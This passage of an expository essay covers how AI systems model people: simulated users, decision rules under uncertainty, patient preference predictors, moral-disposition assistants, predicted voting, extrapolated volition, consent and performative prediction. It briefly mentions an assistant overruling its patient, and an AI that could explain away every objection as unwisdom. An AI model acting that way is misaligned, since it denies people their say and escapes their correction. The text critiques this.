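The role-play chatbot had improved by 20 points when judged only by conversations with its own training partner. In a test with real people, 283 participants worked on a piece of writing with two chatbots side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the role-play chatbot to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the chatbot trained with the more realistic user to the untrained one 58% of the time, and to the role-play chatbot 57% of the time.

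Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to role-playing users being too predictable and cooperative. Real people leave things out, rephrase confusingly and lose patience. In automated tests, giving the role-players personalities, such as an impatient one, helped but did not close the gap. A larger role-playing language model brought no significant gain, but a larger model trained on real messages produced a better chatbot.

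Participants chose the replies they liked in writing tasks, and the gain from 50% to 58% was modest. The results don't establish that the chatbot served its users' considered interests. But they confirm with real people the doubt about *PolicySim*'s gains, which is that a score can rise inside a simulation without any benefit outside it.

Testing assistants on simulated users causes similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulated ones on tasks where AI agents carry out users' requests. The simulated users made the tasks easier, which inflated the agents' success rates, and gave uniformly positive feedback where real people expressed dissatisfaction. The results of an automatic check for task completion were also unrelated to how good people thought the service was. A developer relying on these simulations would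 overestimate both how often an agent succeeds and how satisfied people are when it does.

### Choosing when the model may be wrong

An AI that doubts its model of a person can keep several models and weigh their forecasts. Averaging over models extends the expected-value formula by one step:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{m} P(m) \sum_{h} P_m(h \mid a)\, V_m(a,h)$$

Here *m* is one model, *P*(*m*) is the probability that it is right, and *P*<sub>m</sub> and *V*<sub>m</sub> are its forecasts and values.

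Suppose the patient has given no clear answer about her son. The assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that she forgets her pills and would welcome his help, and a 20% chance that she skips them on purpose and would feel betrayed. It can tell him now, do nothing, or send reminders for a week and see what happens. If she is forgetful, the reminders are worth 1 and the assistant then tells him. If she is skipping the pills on purpose, the reminders cost 1 and it leaves the matter there:

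| Action | She forgets | She skips on purpose | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her son now | 10 | −20 | 4 | −20 |
| Send reminders for a week, then decide | 11 | −1 | 8.6 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the only choices were telling him now and doing nothing, averaging would favour telling him. The week of reminders scores higher because it lets the assistant find out which model is right. Even if the week pointed to the wrong model 20% of the time, it would be worth 6.2. Averaging too early leaves out the value of this information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that an AI can safely replace its uncertainty about goals with an average only when it cannot learn any more about them.

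Training can apply the same idea by pairing an agent with many kinds of partner. Carroll and colleagues suggested this in 2019, noting that no single model of a person would need to be accurate if the models together covered the ways people behave. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent that had practised with partners following deliberately different habits played the ring-shaped kitchen with 25 people. It was the only one of four agents to average a higher score than people paired with a human expert.

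Averaging gives no weight to a model that nobody thought of, and too much influence to an unlikely model with enormous stakes. A 1% chance that an action is worth 3,000 adds 30 to its average, enough to outweigh everything in the table. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* argues that an AI may similarly pursue a goal that people almost certainly don't have, if that goal is easy enough to satisfy on a vast scale.

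An AI can remove that influence by guarding against the worst case, which means picking the action whose worst result is least bad and ignoring possible gains. In the table, that action is doing nothing. This rule is sensible if betrayal would be catastrophic, but here it gives up a likely benefit to avoid a loss of 1. If the list of models is long enough, almost any action will turn out badly under at least one of them, including doing nothing when the medicine keeps the patient alive.

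Under a milder rule, the AI works out how far each action falls short of the best one available according to each model. This shortfall is called regret, and the AI chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 20 for telling the son now, 11 for doing nothing and 1 for sending reminders, so the AI sends reminders.

The AI can also favour actions that it can undo. It can stop sending reminders, but it can't make the son forget what he has heard. An AI that calculated perfectly would not need a separate rule, because averaging over its models already favours keeping options open. The rule is useful when the AI's list of models leaves out the right one. If the patient has quarrelled with her son and the AI never considered that, a week of reminders would still do little harm.

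Waiting can itself do harm, because for some drugs the effects of a week of missed doses can't be undone. The assistant also has to use its model of the patient to judge what is reversible. It may count the reminders as harmless because it can stop them at any time, even though they have already annoyed the patient enough to stop reading its messages.

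## Acting on what a model says people want

The medicine assistant can ask its patient whether to tell her son about the missed doses. But an AI cannot ask an unconscious patient, or ask a million people about every choice it makes for them. In such cases a designer may have the AI use a model's prediction of the answer instead. The prediction then helps to set *V*, the value of each outcome, so an error in the prediction can give the AI the wrong goal.

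### Predicting what a patient would choose

When a patient loses the capacity to decide, doctors in many countries turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who tries to choose as the patient would have. Ethicists call this substituted judgement. David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, told Kusterbeck of Relias Media that by some estimates someone other than the patient makes more than 75% of end-of-life decisions. Only about 20% of people have named a surrogate. For everyone else, clinicians follow a legal order of next of kin.

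Relatives often guess wrong about what a patient would want. A 2006 review by Wendler and two colleagues found that relatives predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports that they do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand may not help much, since *I Wish I Knew* reports that such conversations seem only to make relatives less likely to answer "I don't know". Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes research in which surrogates' own values, and their assumptions about life with dementia, seemed to affect whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment.

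Wendler and Annette Rid formally proposed a computer alternative, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey a large population about hypothetical medical situations and record characteristics such as each person's age, religion, education and attitudes. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which choices. Doctors could then enter an unconscious patient's characteristics to get the probability that the patient would want a treatment.

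Earp and colleagues illustrate the limits of this with the case of S, a married 26-year-old who has been in a vegetative state since her heart stopped six months ago. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The original predictor might indicate that most young women of her background would not want this. Earp's team propose a personalised predictor, a language model fine-tuned on S's own emails, medical records and questionnaire answers, which might predict that S would. It would also estimate how strongly she held that preference and how much say she would have wanted her family to have.

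*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by a team led by Georg Starke, presented the first working predictor. It used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. About 800 of them had partners who answered for them, according to the podcast episode Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*. In a second test, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between two treatments and had it predict others (*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*). The treatments differed in expected survival, health limitations and cost. The 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real cancer patients' answers.

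| Who predicted | What they predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives in the 2006 review | Treatment choices | 68% |
| Partners in the Swiss study | Resuscitation | about 58% |
| Best model in the Swiss study | Resuscitation | 70.6% |
| GPT-4, given 28 earlier choices | Choice between two treatments | 70.5% |

The lead over the Swiss partners is easy to overrate. Many partners said they didn't know, so their score depends on how the researchers counted that answer. As with digital twins, the model's score also needs to be compared with the score from predicting the most common answer for everyone. GPT-4 also needed more than five earlier choices to do much better than a coin toss, scoring 53% with five and 64% with ten.

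According to Code & Cure, demographic facts such as age and sex predicted the Swiss participants' wishes better than their medical history or stated values. This counts against the personalised version, which is supposed to predict better by using information specific to the individual.

Earp's collaborators in Singapore have built a prototype. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports that it agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. This would be a weaker test than the others if participants saw the system's suggestion before settling on their own answer. The project page also cites *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), in which 15 people trained an agent to make medical decisions for them. Nine changed at least one stated preference over five rounds. Patients also change their minds outside the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*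 cites a review in which about 30% made unpredictable changes to their wishes about end-of-life care. A predictor that accurately reflects someone's record can therefore still be wrong about what they would say today.

Even when a model's probability is accurate, the right decision also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a patient would want resuscitation. If the model is scored on accuracy, its best answer is "no". But if withholding resuscitation from someone who wants it is three times as bad as giving it to someone who doesn't, doctors should resuscitate whenever the chance is above 25%. The factor of three is a value judgement, and patients would disagree about it. This is a good reason for a predictor to estimate how strongly people hold their preferences, as Earp's team propose.

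### Checking the guess

Researchers usually test predictors on healthy people and imaginary situations, because real cases rarely reveal the right answer. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that a patient who dies can't confirm the choice, and one who recovers may have changed so much that they now give a different answer than they would have before.

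*Should an AI copy of you help decide* describes a project at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, that aims to predict patients' preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time. The project can verify a prediction only if the patient survives. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse life support and doctors follow the prediction, the patient dies and the error almost never enters the records. If it wrongly predicts that the patient would accept, the patient may survive and report the mistake. A hospital that learned from these records would conclude that its model predicts too often that patients would accept treatment.

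Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose capacity, for example by predicting their wishes from older records and comparing the predictions with what they say shortly before they lose it. That would avoid the bias, but only for patients whose decline doctors can foresee.

### Whether a correct guess respects the patient

Some critics would object even to a predictor that was always right. On their view, respecting a patient's autonomy means deciding for the reasons the patient would have acted on. "Most women of 26 would refuse" was never one of S's reasons, so a doctor who relies on it treats her as a member of a category, even if she would have refused.

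Earp's answer to this objection was the personalised predictor, which draws on what S wrote and did. In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) objected that a language model can't grasp the personal reasoning behind a preference, and that it may fall back on the views most common in its original training data. The second worry is testable. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) gave four language models medical cases with and without a statement of the patient's values, and found that their default leanings differed when no values were stated. If S's emails contain little about illness, her personalised prediction may depend on which company's model the hospital bought.

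Earp's team reply that relatives also guess, from incomplete memories and under great stress, and doctors consult them anyway. They add that it helps to know whether a patient would want treatment, even if nobody knows why. A model could also cite its evidence. In their example, it cites an email John wrote after a stroke left a friend's father unable to communicate. John said this saddened him and that he would never want to be kept alive like that.

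The comparison with relatives answers the objection about accuracy. It answers the objection about autonomy less well, because a patient may have trusted her husband to decide even if he was likely to predict her wishes wrongly. But only about a fifth of people have formally appointed someone to decide for them. When the law picks a relative from a list, that relative's authority doesn't come from the patient's choice either, so the case for consulting a more accurate predictor is much stronger, and it is strongest for patients with no relatives.

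Marchegiani (2026) argues that personalised predictors are either unhelpful or unnecessary, and this is a real difficulty. If a patient's emails state her wishes, someone could read them, and if they don't, the model has to infer her view of tube feeding from messages about holidays. But much useful evidence lies between these extremes, such as the remarks in Park's interviews that implied an answer without stating it. Even when the emails do state her wishes, her husband won't read 30 years of them at the hospital, but a model could.

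### An assistant with its user's morals

A digital assistant makes smaller decisions, but many more of them. It might decide whether to give up a place in an online queue to a man in a wheelchair, or whether to buy ethically sourced coffee when a cheaper one is available. In *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) propose a way for the assistant to decide as its user would.

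Their model represents a moral outlook as a set of dispositions, which are tendencies to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Each disposition has the form:

$$(\text{setting},\ \text{available actions}) \mapsto \text{chosen action}$$

A setting is a list of true-or-false features, such as "private property" or "someone needs help". The model represents each action by four ratings from 1 to 5 so that the assistant can generalise. The ratings are for the action's consequences for others, its consequences for the user, how well it fits social norms and how well it fits the user's own experience.

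The assistant learns from a questionnaire. In one scenario, the user passes a private park with ripe fruit on the trees, an open gate and nobody about, and says whether they would go in and take some. They then justify the choice with four ratings of their own. The program compares these, *u*, with the ratings *v* that the questionnaire's designer gave the action:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i \min(u_i, v_i)}{\sum_i \max(u_i, v_i)}$$

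If the similarity is high enough, the program records a disposition. Otherwise it discards the answer as inconsistent. Donati and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 in the fruit example. The second row below applies the same threshold to ratings they give for another scenario, in which the user stops to help a post office clerk whose queueing machine has broken down:

| User's choice | Designer's ratings | User's ratings | Similarity | Recorded? |
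|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the fruit | 1, 4, 1, 3 | 1, 5, 1, 5 | 9/12 = 0.75 | Yes |
| Helps the clerk | 5, 2, 4, 1 | 5, 2, 2, 5 | 10/16 = 0.63 | No |

So the assistant would learn that its user takes fruit but nothing about her helpfulness. She helped the clerk because of her own experience, but the designer expected people to help because of social norms. A lower threshold would keep both answers, though which answers count would still depend on the designer's view of why people do things.

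When the assistant meets a new situation, it can find the recorded setting that differs from it in the fewest features, then choose the action whose ratings are closest to those of the user's earlier choice. Donati and colleagues leave the exact rule open, but they are firmer that the law and other fixed constraints come first. The user's dispositions guide the assistant only where those constraints leave it a choice. For instance, a care robot would have to keep every patient safe, but might refrain from forcing a pill on a patient if doing so would injure the patient's dignity. They stress that recording a dubious preference does not mean endorsing it or carrying it out.

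The best argument for such an assistant is that these small decisions will reflect somebody's values anyway. If they aren't the user's values, they will probably be those of the company that set the defaults.

The questionnaire asks what people would do, but the assistant treats the answer as what they want done for them. Someone who would take the fruit might be ashamed of it and prefer an assistant that never did anything similar. A second question, "Would you want your assistant to do this?", would show whether people want the assistant to act as they would. Donati and colleagues have not yet tested the model on users.

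Evidence from a related problem suggests that a program can learn people's moral choices, though prompting a chatbot with examples may not work. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of one person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. The examples led to little or no systematic improvement in the models' predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples predicted 82% of those other decisions correctly, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided.

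People may not welcome moral advice from an AI. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants, who trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human adviser. These advisers applied general moral principles, but an assistant trained on the user's own answers might fare better.

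### Predicted votes

Two people can have AI assistants with different morals, but a hospital with one kidney to allocate has to make a single decision. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu, Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed making such decisions by predicting how everyone would vote. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website where about 1.3 million people had each made around 14 choices about whom a driverless car should hit when its brakes fail.

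From these choices the program estimates a list of weights for each person, β<sub>i</sub>, which measure how much that person cares about features such as the number of people at risk, their ages and whether they are crossing legally. An option with features *x* scores β<sub>i</sub> · *x*, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The program then averages everybody's weights and picks the option that scores highest:

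$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\ \bar{\beta} \cdot x, \qquad \bar{\beta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i$$

The car can apply the averaged weights in an instant, without running 1.3 million models. The program averages weights instead of predicting each person's vote and following the majority because majorities can contradict one another, however accurate the predictions are.

Suppose three voters must choose who gets the kidney: Ann, who is the youngest, Ben, who has waited longest, or Cara, who is the most ill. A model predicts how highly each voter rates each choice:

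| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer Ann to Ben, voters 1 and 2 prefer Ben to Cara, and voters 2 and 3 prefer Cara to Ann. Each patient therefore loses to another by two votes to one, a cycle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If the program compares the patients in pairs, the order its programmer chooses determines who gets the kidney. If it compares Ann with Ben first and then the winner with Cara, Cara gets the kidney. If it compares Ben with Cara first and then the winner with Ann, Ann gets it.

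Adding the scores avoids the cycle and gives the kidney to Ben, but this works only if a point means the same for every voter. If voter 3's scores were doubled, the totals would be 5, 5 and 7, and Cara would win. As with the tea-drinker, people's choices don't show whether they have a strong preference or just follow it consistently. Averaging the estimated weights can therefore give extra influence to people who answer consistently, whether or not they care more.

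Another objection concerns the preferences behind the votes. Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare people of higher social status, and a system that predicted this preference perfectly would program the car to do the same.

*Computational ethics*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, describes a kidney-allocation procedure that treats predicted preferences as a starting point people can reject. Suppose an algorithm gives priority to patients in better general health, which sounds reasonable. Testing then shows that it disadvantages poorer patients, who have more illnesses because they are poor. The designers revise the principle and test it again until the principles fit people's considered judgements, a fit that philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

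Daniel Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) by having the models take part in the discussion. In their case study, fine-tuned language models stand in for members of a group trying to agree on a statement about a contested question. A model succeeds as a representative if the procedure reaches an equivalent outcome with the model in the person's place, even if it doesn't use the person's words.

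This is a sensible standard for studying how groups decide, and the experiments indicated that such training is feasible. But it doesn't ensure that each person is represented accurately. When votes split 90 to 10, a representative could vote the wrong way every time without changing the result, so it would meet the standard while completely misrepresenting its person. Such errors would start to affect results if all the representatives ran on one language model and leaned the same way. For example, a parliament of Pew's digital twins would have overwhelmingly passed a motion about trade with China that most of the people they represented did not support.

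Most people don't have time to take part in most of the decisions that affect them, so without a digital representative they would often have no representative at all. This is a fair argument for letting a digital representative speak, but a weaker one for letting it vote, because a person who attends can be persuaded or walk out, and the group would also have to predict whether the person would have done either.

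### What people would want after reflection

All these systems aim at roughly what people want now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a very powerful AI should aim instead at what it predicts humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B serves his wish better than giving him the box he asked for. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to choices people make because they lack wisdom. The AI would act where people's predicted wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

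Paul Christiano, a researcher who later helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, gave a more formal version in a 2012 essay on indirect normativity. It defines the AI's goal in three steps. The first is a precise mathematical description of a particular person, inferred from extensive data about how that person thinks and responds. The second defines, also mathematically, a simulated world where that person has as much time and computing power as they want to study, argue with copies of themselves and consult whatever experts they manage to create. In the third, the simulated person writes down a way of scoring outcomes, which becomes *V*. The AI only has to estimate the simulation's result, without anyone running it, as a mathematician can form a view about a calculation too long to finish.

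Both proposals address reflective approval, and both depend on a forecast that no observation can check. Fred will never think for a thousand years, so nobody can observe what he would want afterwards. Even if he did, his conclusions would show only where one course of reflection led. Another might have led elsewhere, because people's conclusions can depend on which arguments they hear first and whom they discuss them with. "What Fred would want on reflection" may therefore have no single answer until somebody specifies how he reflects, and that choice already favours some values over others.

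Defenders reply that Christiano's definition specifies the reflection, so the question has a definite answer even if nobody can look it up. That is true, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI's estimate is close or that the simulated person's verdict should govern anyone. A more practical answer is to test the method over shorter periods. Researchers could predict how people's views will change after a weekend of briefings and debate, then hold the weekend. Success would be evidence that the method works over a weekend. Applying it to centuries of reflection would mean relying on the model far outside the conditions of the test, which is where the models of people described so far have done worst.

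Yudkowsky also proposed safeguards in case the forecast is wrong. One was to require wider agreement among people's predicted wishes to make something happen than to prevent it. He also considered a "last judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only accept or veto it. This would catch some disasters, but an ordinary person with today's opinions would be judging conclusions that are supposed to be wiser, and might well veto good surprises along with bad ones.

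The best argument for extrapolation is that treating people's present wishes as final is also risky. An AI built in 1700 to serve the settled views of its makers would have protected slavery. But extrapolation also lets an AI explain away every objection. The medicine assistant overruled its patient because it overestimated how often she answered wrongly. An AI that aims at what wiser versions of people would want can attribute any refusal to a lack of wisdom, and no evidence would force it to reconsider.

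### Consent that nobody gave

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgement into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that doctors ought to follow that decision. A model can help only with the factual question.

Some moral theories hold that the right act is the one that best satisfies people's informed preferences. If so, a perfect forecast of those preferences would nearly settle what to do. But the forecast can't show that the theory is right, and even someone who accepts the theory has to decide whose preferences count. A perfect model might show that everyone in a village would, on reflection, like to have a neighbour's land, but that would not entitle them to it.

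Consent raises a separate problem, because giving it is an act. When a patient agrees to an operation, she makes it permissible for the surgeon to cut her. A forecast that she would agree does not make it permissible, however accurate it is, so a surgeon who is 99% sure that a conscious patient will say yes still has to ask her. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the same point about agreements people would have made, writing that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

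This conflicts with the earlier calculation about telling the patient's son. If the assistant is 97% sure that the patient would welcome it, telling him without asking her scores 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 20 = 9.1, while asking first scores 0.97 × 10 − 1 = 8.7, even if she always answers correctly. That calculation treats her answer only as evidence about what is good for her. If her say also matters in its own right, the assistant can subtract a penalty for acting without it, and any penalty above 0.4 makes asking better. As with lying, though, only a rule would make the assistant ask no matter how sure it was.

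Predicted consent has a proper use when actual consent is impossible to get. Doctors operate on unconscious accident victims because they can't ask, waiting would do serious harm and they know of no refusal. Predicting more accurately what the patient would want improves such decisions, but it doesn't justify acting without consent when someone could have asked, or could have waited until the patient woke up.

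People can also review a model's predictions and consent to them while they are still able to. Some of the commentators Earp and colleagues discuss suggest that a personalised predictor could draft a person's advance directive, the document that records their wishes for future treatment. The person would then read, correct and sign it. Doctors would be following the person's instructions in the situations the directive covered, but would still have to guess in any it left out.

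## When people react to being predicted

Unlike the weather, people can change what they do in response to a forecast. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, discusses a standard example in which an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant other crops, so there is no glut and the price may even rise. Reactions can also make a useful forecast look like a bad one. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a disease that spreads less than predicted because the prediction led the authorities to act.

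An ethical calculus can allow for this by treating the announcement of a forecast as part of the action *a*, so that *P*(*h* | *a*) covers how people respond to hearing it. But the right forecast then depends on people's response, which depends on the forecast. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

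### A forecast that survives its own publication

Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern. Herbert Simon's was about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* was mainly about prices. Both relied on the same mathematics. Let *P* be the published forecast and *R*(*P*) the outcome once people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if *R*(*P*) = *P*, which makes *P* a "fixed point" of *R*.

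Such a point must exist if the outcome always lies between a lowest value *k* and a highest value *K*, and if *R* is continuous, meaning that gradually changing the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The argument takes three steps:

1. If the forecaster publishes *k*, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, so *R*(*P*) − *P* is zero or positive.
2. If the forecaster publishes *K*, the outcome can't be higher than the forecast, so *R*(*P*) − *P* is zero or negative.
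3. As the forecast rises from *k* to *K*, the difference changes without jumping, so it must equal zero somewhere on the way.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

Suppose people are less likely to vote when they expect a high turnout, so that turnout is 0.6 − 0.5 × the forecast. A forecast of 0.6 then produces a turnout of 0.3. Only a forecast of 0.4 comes true, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If people react more strongly, and turnout is 0.6 − 1.5 × the forecast, the only forecast that comes true is 0.24.

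A forecaster who doesn't know these formulas might use each election's turnout as the forecast for the next:

| Election | Forecast (slope −0.5) | Turnout | Forecast (slope −1.5) | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.150 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.413 | 0.038 | 0.544 |
| 5 | 0.413 | 0.394 | 0.544 | 0 |

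With the milder reaction, the forecast's distance from 0.4 halves each time. With the stronger one, its distance from 0.24 grows by half each time, even though the first forecast was only 0.06 too high. By the fifth election the formula gives a negative turnout, so nobody votes, and turnout then alternates between 0.6 and 0. A self-confirming forecast exists in both cases, but this method finds it only if the slope is between −1 and 1.

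A more cautious forecaster could move only halfway from the last forecast to the last turnout. With the stronger reaction, the forecasts would then be 0.3, 0.225, 0.244, 0.239 and so on, approaching 0.24. If the relationship between forecast and turnout is a straight line, the forecaster could instead work out its slope from the first two elections and go directly to 0.24. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves a similar result for prediction programs. When reactions follow a straight line, two consecutive updates are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback and the self-confirming forecast.

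Real reactions are harder to learn. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster must know *R* in full, including how far people will believe the forecast. A correct public forecast may therefore exist even if no forecaster ever finds it.

Most critics have attacked the assumption of continuity, and Harel collects several of their examples. Ten voters cannot give a candidate 25% of the vote, people read a forecast of 42.8752% as 43%, and shops charge $39.99 because they believe sales drop sharply at $40. The first two matter little in a large election. If voters round the forecast to the nearest percentage point and the slope is −0.5, turnout moves in steps of half a point, so some forecast will still be right to within a point. Large jumps are a problem, however. If turnout is 0.7 after any forecast up to 0.5 and 0.4 after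 any higher one, no single forecast can come true.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in a well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) objects that the burden of Simon's proof is not really mathematical. The objection is fair, because the theorem assumes that people react smoothly, and somebody has to check whether they do.

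People can also react in ways nobody has thought of. In Harel's example, a physicist correctly predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth, given existing technology, and the forecast leads an engineer to invent a way to stop it. A model trained on past reactions could not have included that reaction.

### Stable forecasts and good ones

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

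In their notation, θ stands for a model's settings and *D*(θ) for the data that result when people live with that model's predictions. The loss ℓ(*Z*; θ) measures the model's error on a case *Z*. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have done better on the data it produced:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\; \ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when every model is judged on the data it would itself produce:

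$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\; \ell(Z;\theta)$$

The only difference is in *D*. Retraining a stable model on the latest data produces the same model, so the bank has no reason to change it. But a different model might have led people to behave more predictably.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of applicants. Members of the stronger group repay with probability 0.7 and members of the weaker group with probability 0.3, plus 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5) in each case, because a better forecast earns a cheaper loan. For the stronger group:

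| Forecast | Actual chance of repaying | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (ignores reactions) | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| 0.75 (stable) | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 0.83 (optimal) | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is exactly right, but the exaggerated one has a lower average error because it makes applicants more likely to repay, and near-certain outcomes are easier to predict. The weaker group is pushed in the opposite direction. The bank gets its best score by forecasting a 17% chance of repayment, and the resulting terms lower the actual chance from 25% to 23%. A bank that trained its model purely for accuracy would therefore have a reason to make its weakest customers slightly worse off.

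Perdomo's later paper has a more extreme case. Suppose that after any forecast up to 0.5 the true chance is 0.01 higher than the forecast, and after any higher forecast it is 0.01 lower. A forecaster who mixes 0.5 with a slightly higher figure is almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as predicted. But the average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible here, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, cuts the error to 0.01. If the event were an illness, these two forecasts would be equally accurate, but a forecast of 0 would leave almost everybody healthy and a forecast of 1 would make almost everybody ill.

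An ethical calculus has to use *V* to choose between those two forecasts. Perdomo notes that a modeller can score a forecast by the outcomes it leads to instead of by its accuracy, and an ethical calculus would score forecasts this way.

Forecasters who are unsure how people will react have another reason to publish a figure that differs from the outcome they expect. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that a forecaster should publish an unbiased forecast if they know exactly how a decision-maker will react, but generally shouldn't if they are unsure. In the turnout example, suppose the slope is equally likely to be −0.3 or −0.7. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 0.393, although turnout will then average 0.403. The lower forecast reduces the expected error because the unknown slope multiplies a smaller number.

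### When retraining settles down

Companies usually deal with changing behaviour by retraining their models on recent data, as the turnout forecaster did. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model, and β limits how fast the slope of that curve can change as the model or the data change. The condition means that people's reactions must be weak compared with how sharply the loss rises away from the best model. For squared error in the turnout example, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. The milder reaction, with an ε of 0.5, meets this condition, and the stronger one, with an ε of 1.5, does not.

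Meeting the condition only narrowly isn't much use in practice. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence slows as the feedback's strength approaches 1, and that the same quantity determines whether a model can give valid margins of error. With a slope of −0.5, four rounds of reforecasting cut the error to less than a tenth of its original size, but with a slope of −0.9 the same reduction takes 22 rounds. Convergence doesn't guarantee a good model either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where retraining converges on the model with the highest error of all.

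Reactions can also change abruptly as predictions change, which violates the condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. In records from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off. In an extreme version, every pupil graduates with help and none does without it. If the model predicts failure, the pupils get help and graduate, so the retrained model predicts success. The next pupils then get no help and fail, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

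Finding a stable model can be very hard even when reactions are smooth. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once the feedback is slightly above the threshold, finding one is as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game. Researchers believe no efficient method can solve either problem.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. They start with a "no-regret" algorithm, which produces a series of models whose average error ends up no higher than that of the best single model in hindsight. Choosing at random among all these models is stable, however people react. In the school example, the algorithm would end up forecasting just under the cut-off half the time and just over it the other half. Half the pupils would graduate, and no other forecast would have fitted those results better.

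But half the pupils would also fail for lack of help. If the model always predicted failure, every pupil would graduate and every prediction would be wrong. The school's mistake is asking for one forecast when it needs two, the chance of graduating with help and the chance without it. An AI that forecasts *P*(*h* | *a*) separately for each action avoids this cycle, because giving help no longer contradicts its forecast. It still has to account for pupils who react to the forecast itself, for example by giving up when they hear that the school expects them to fail.

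### Gaming the rule

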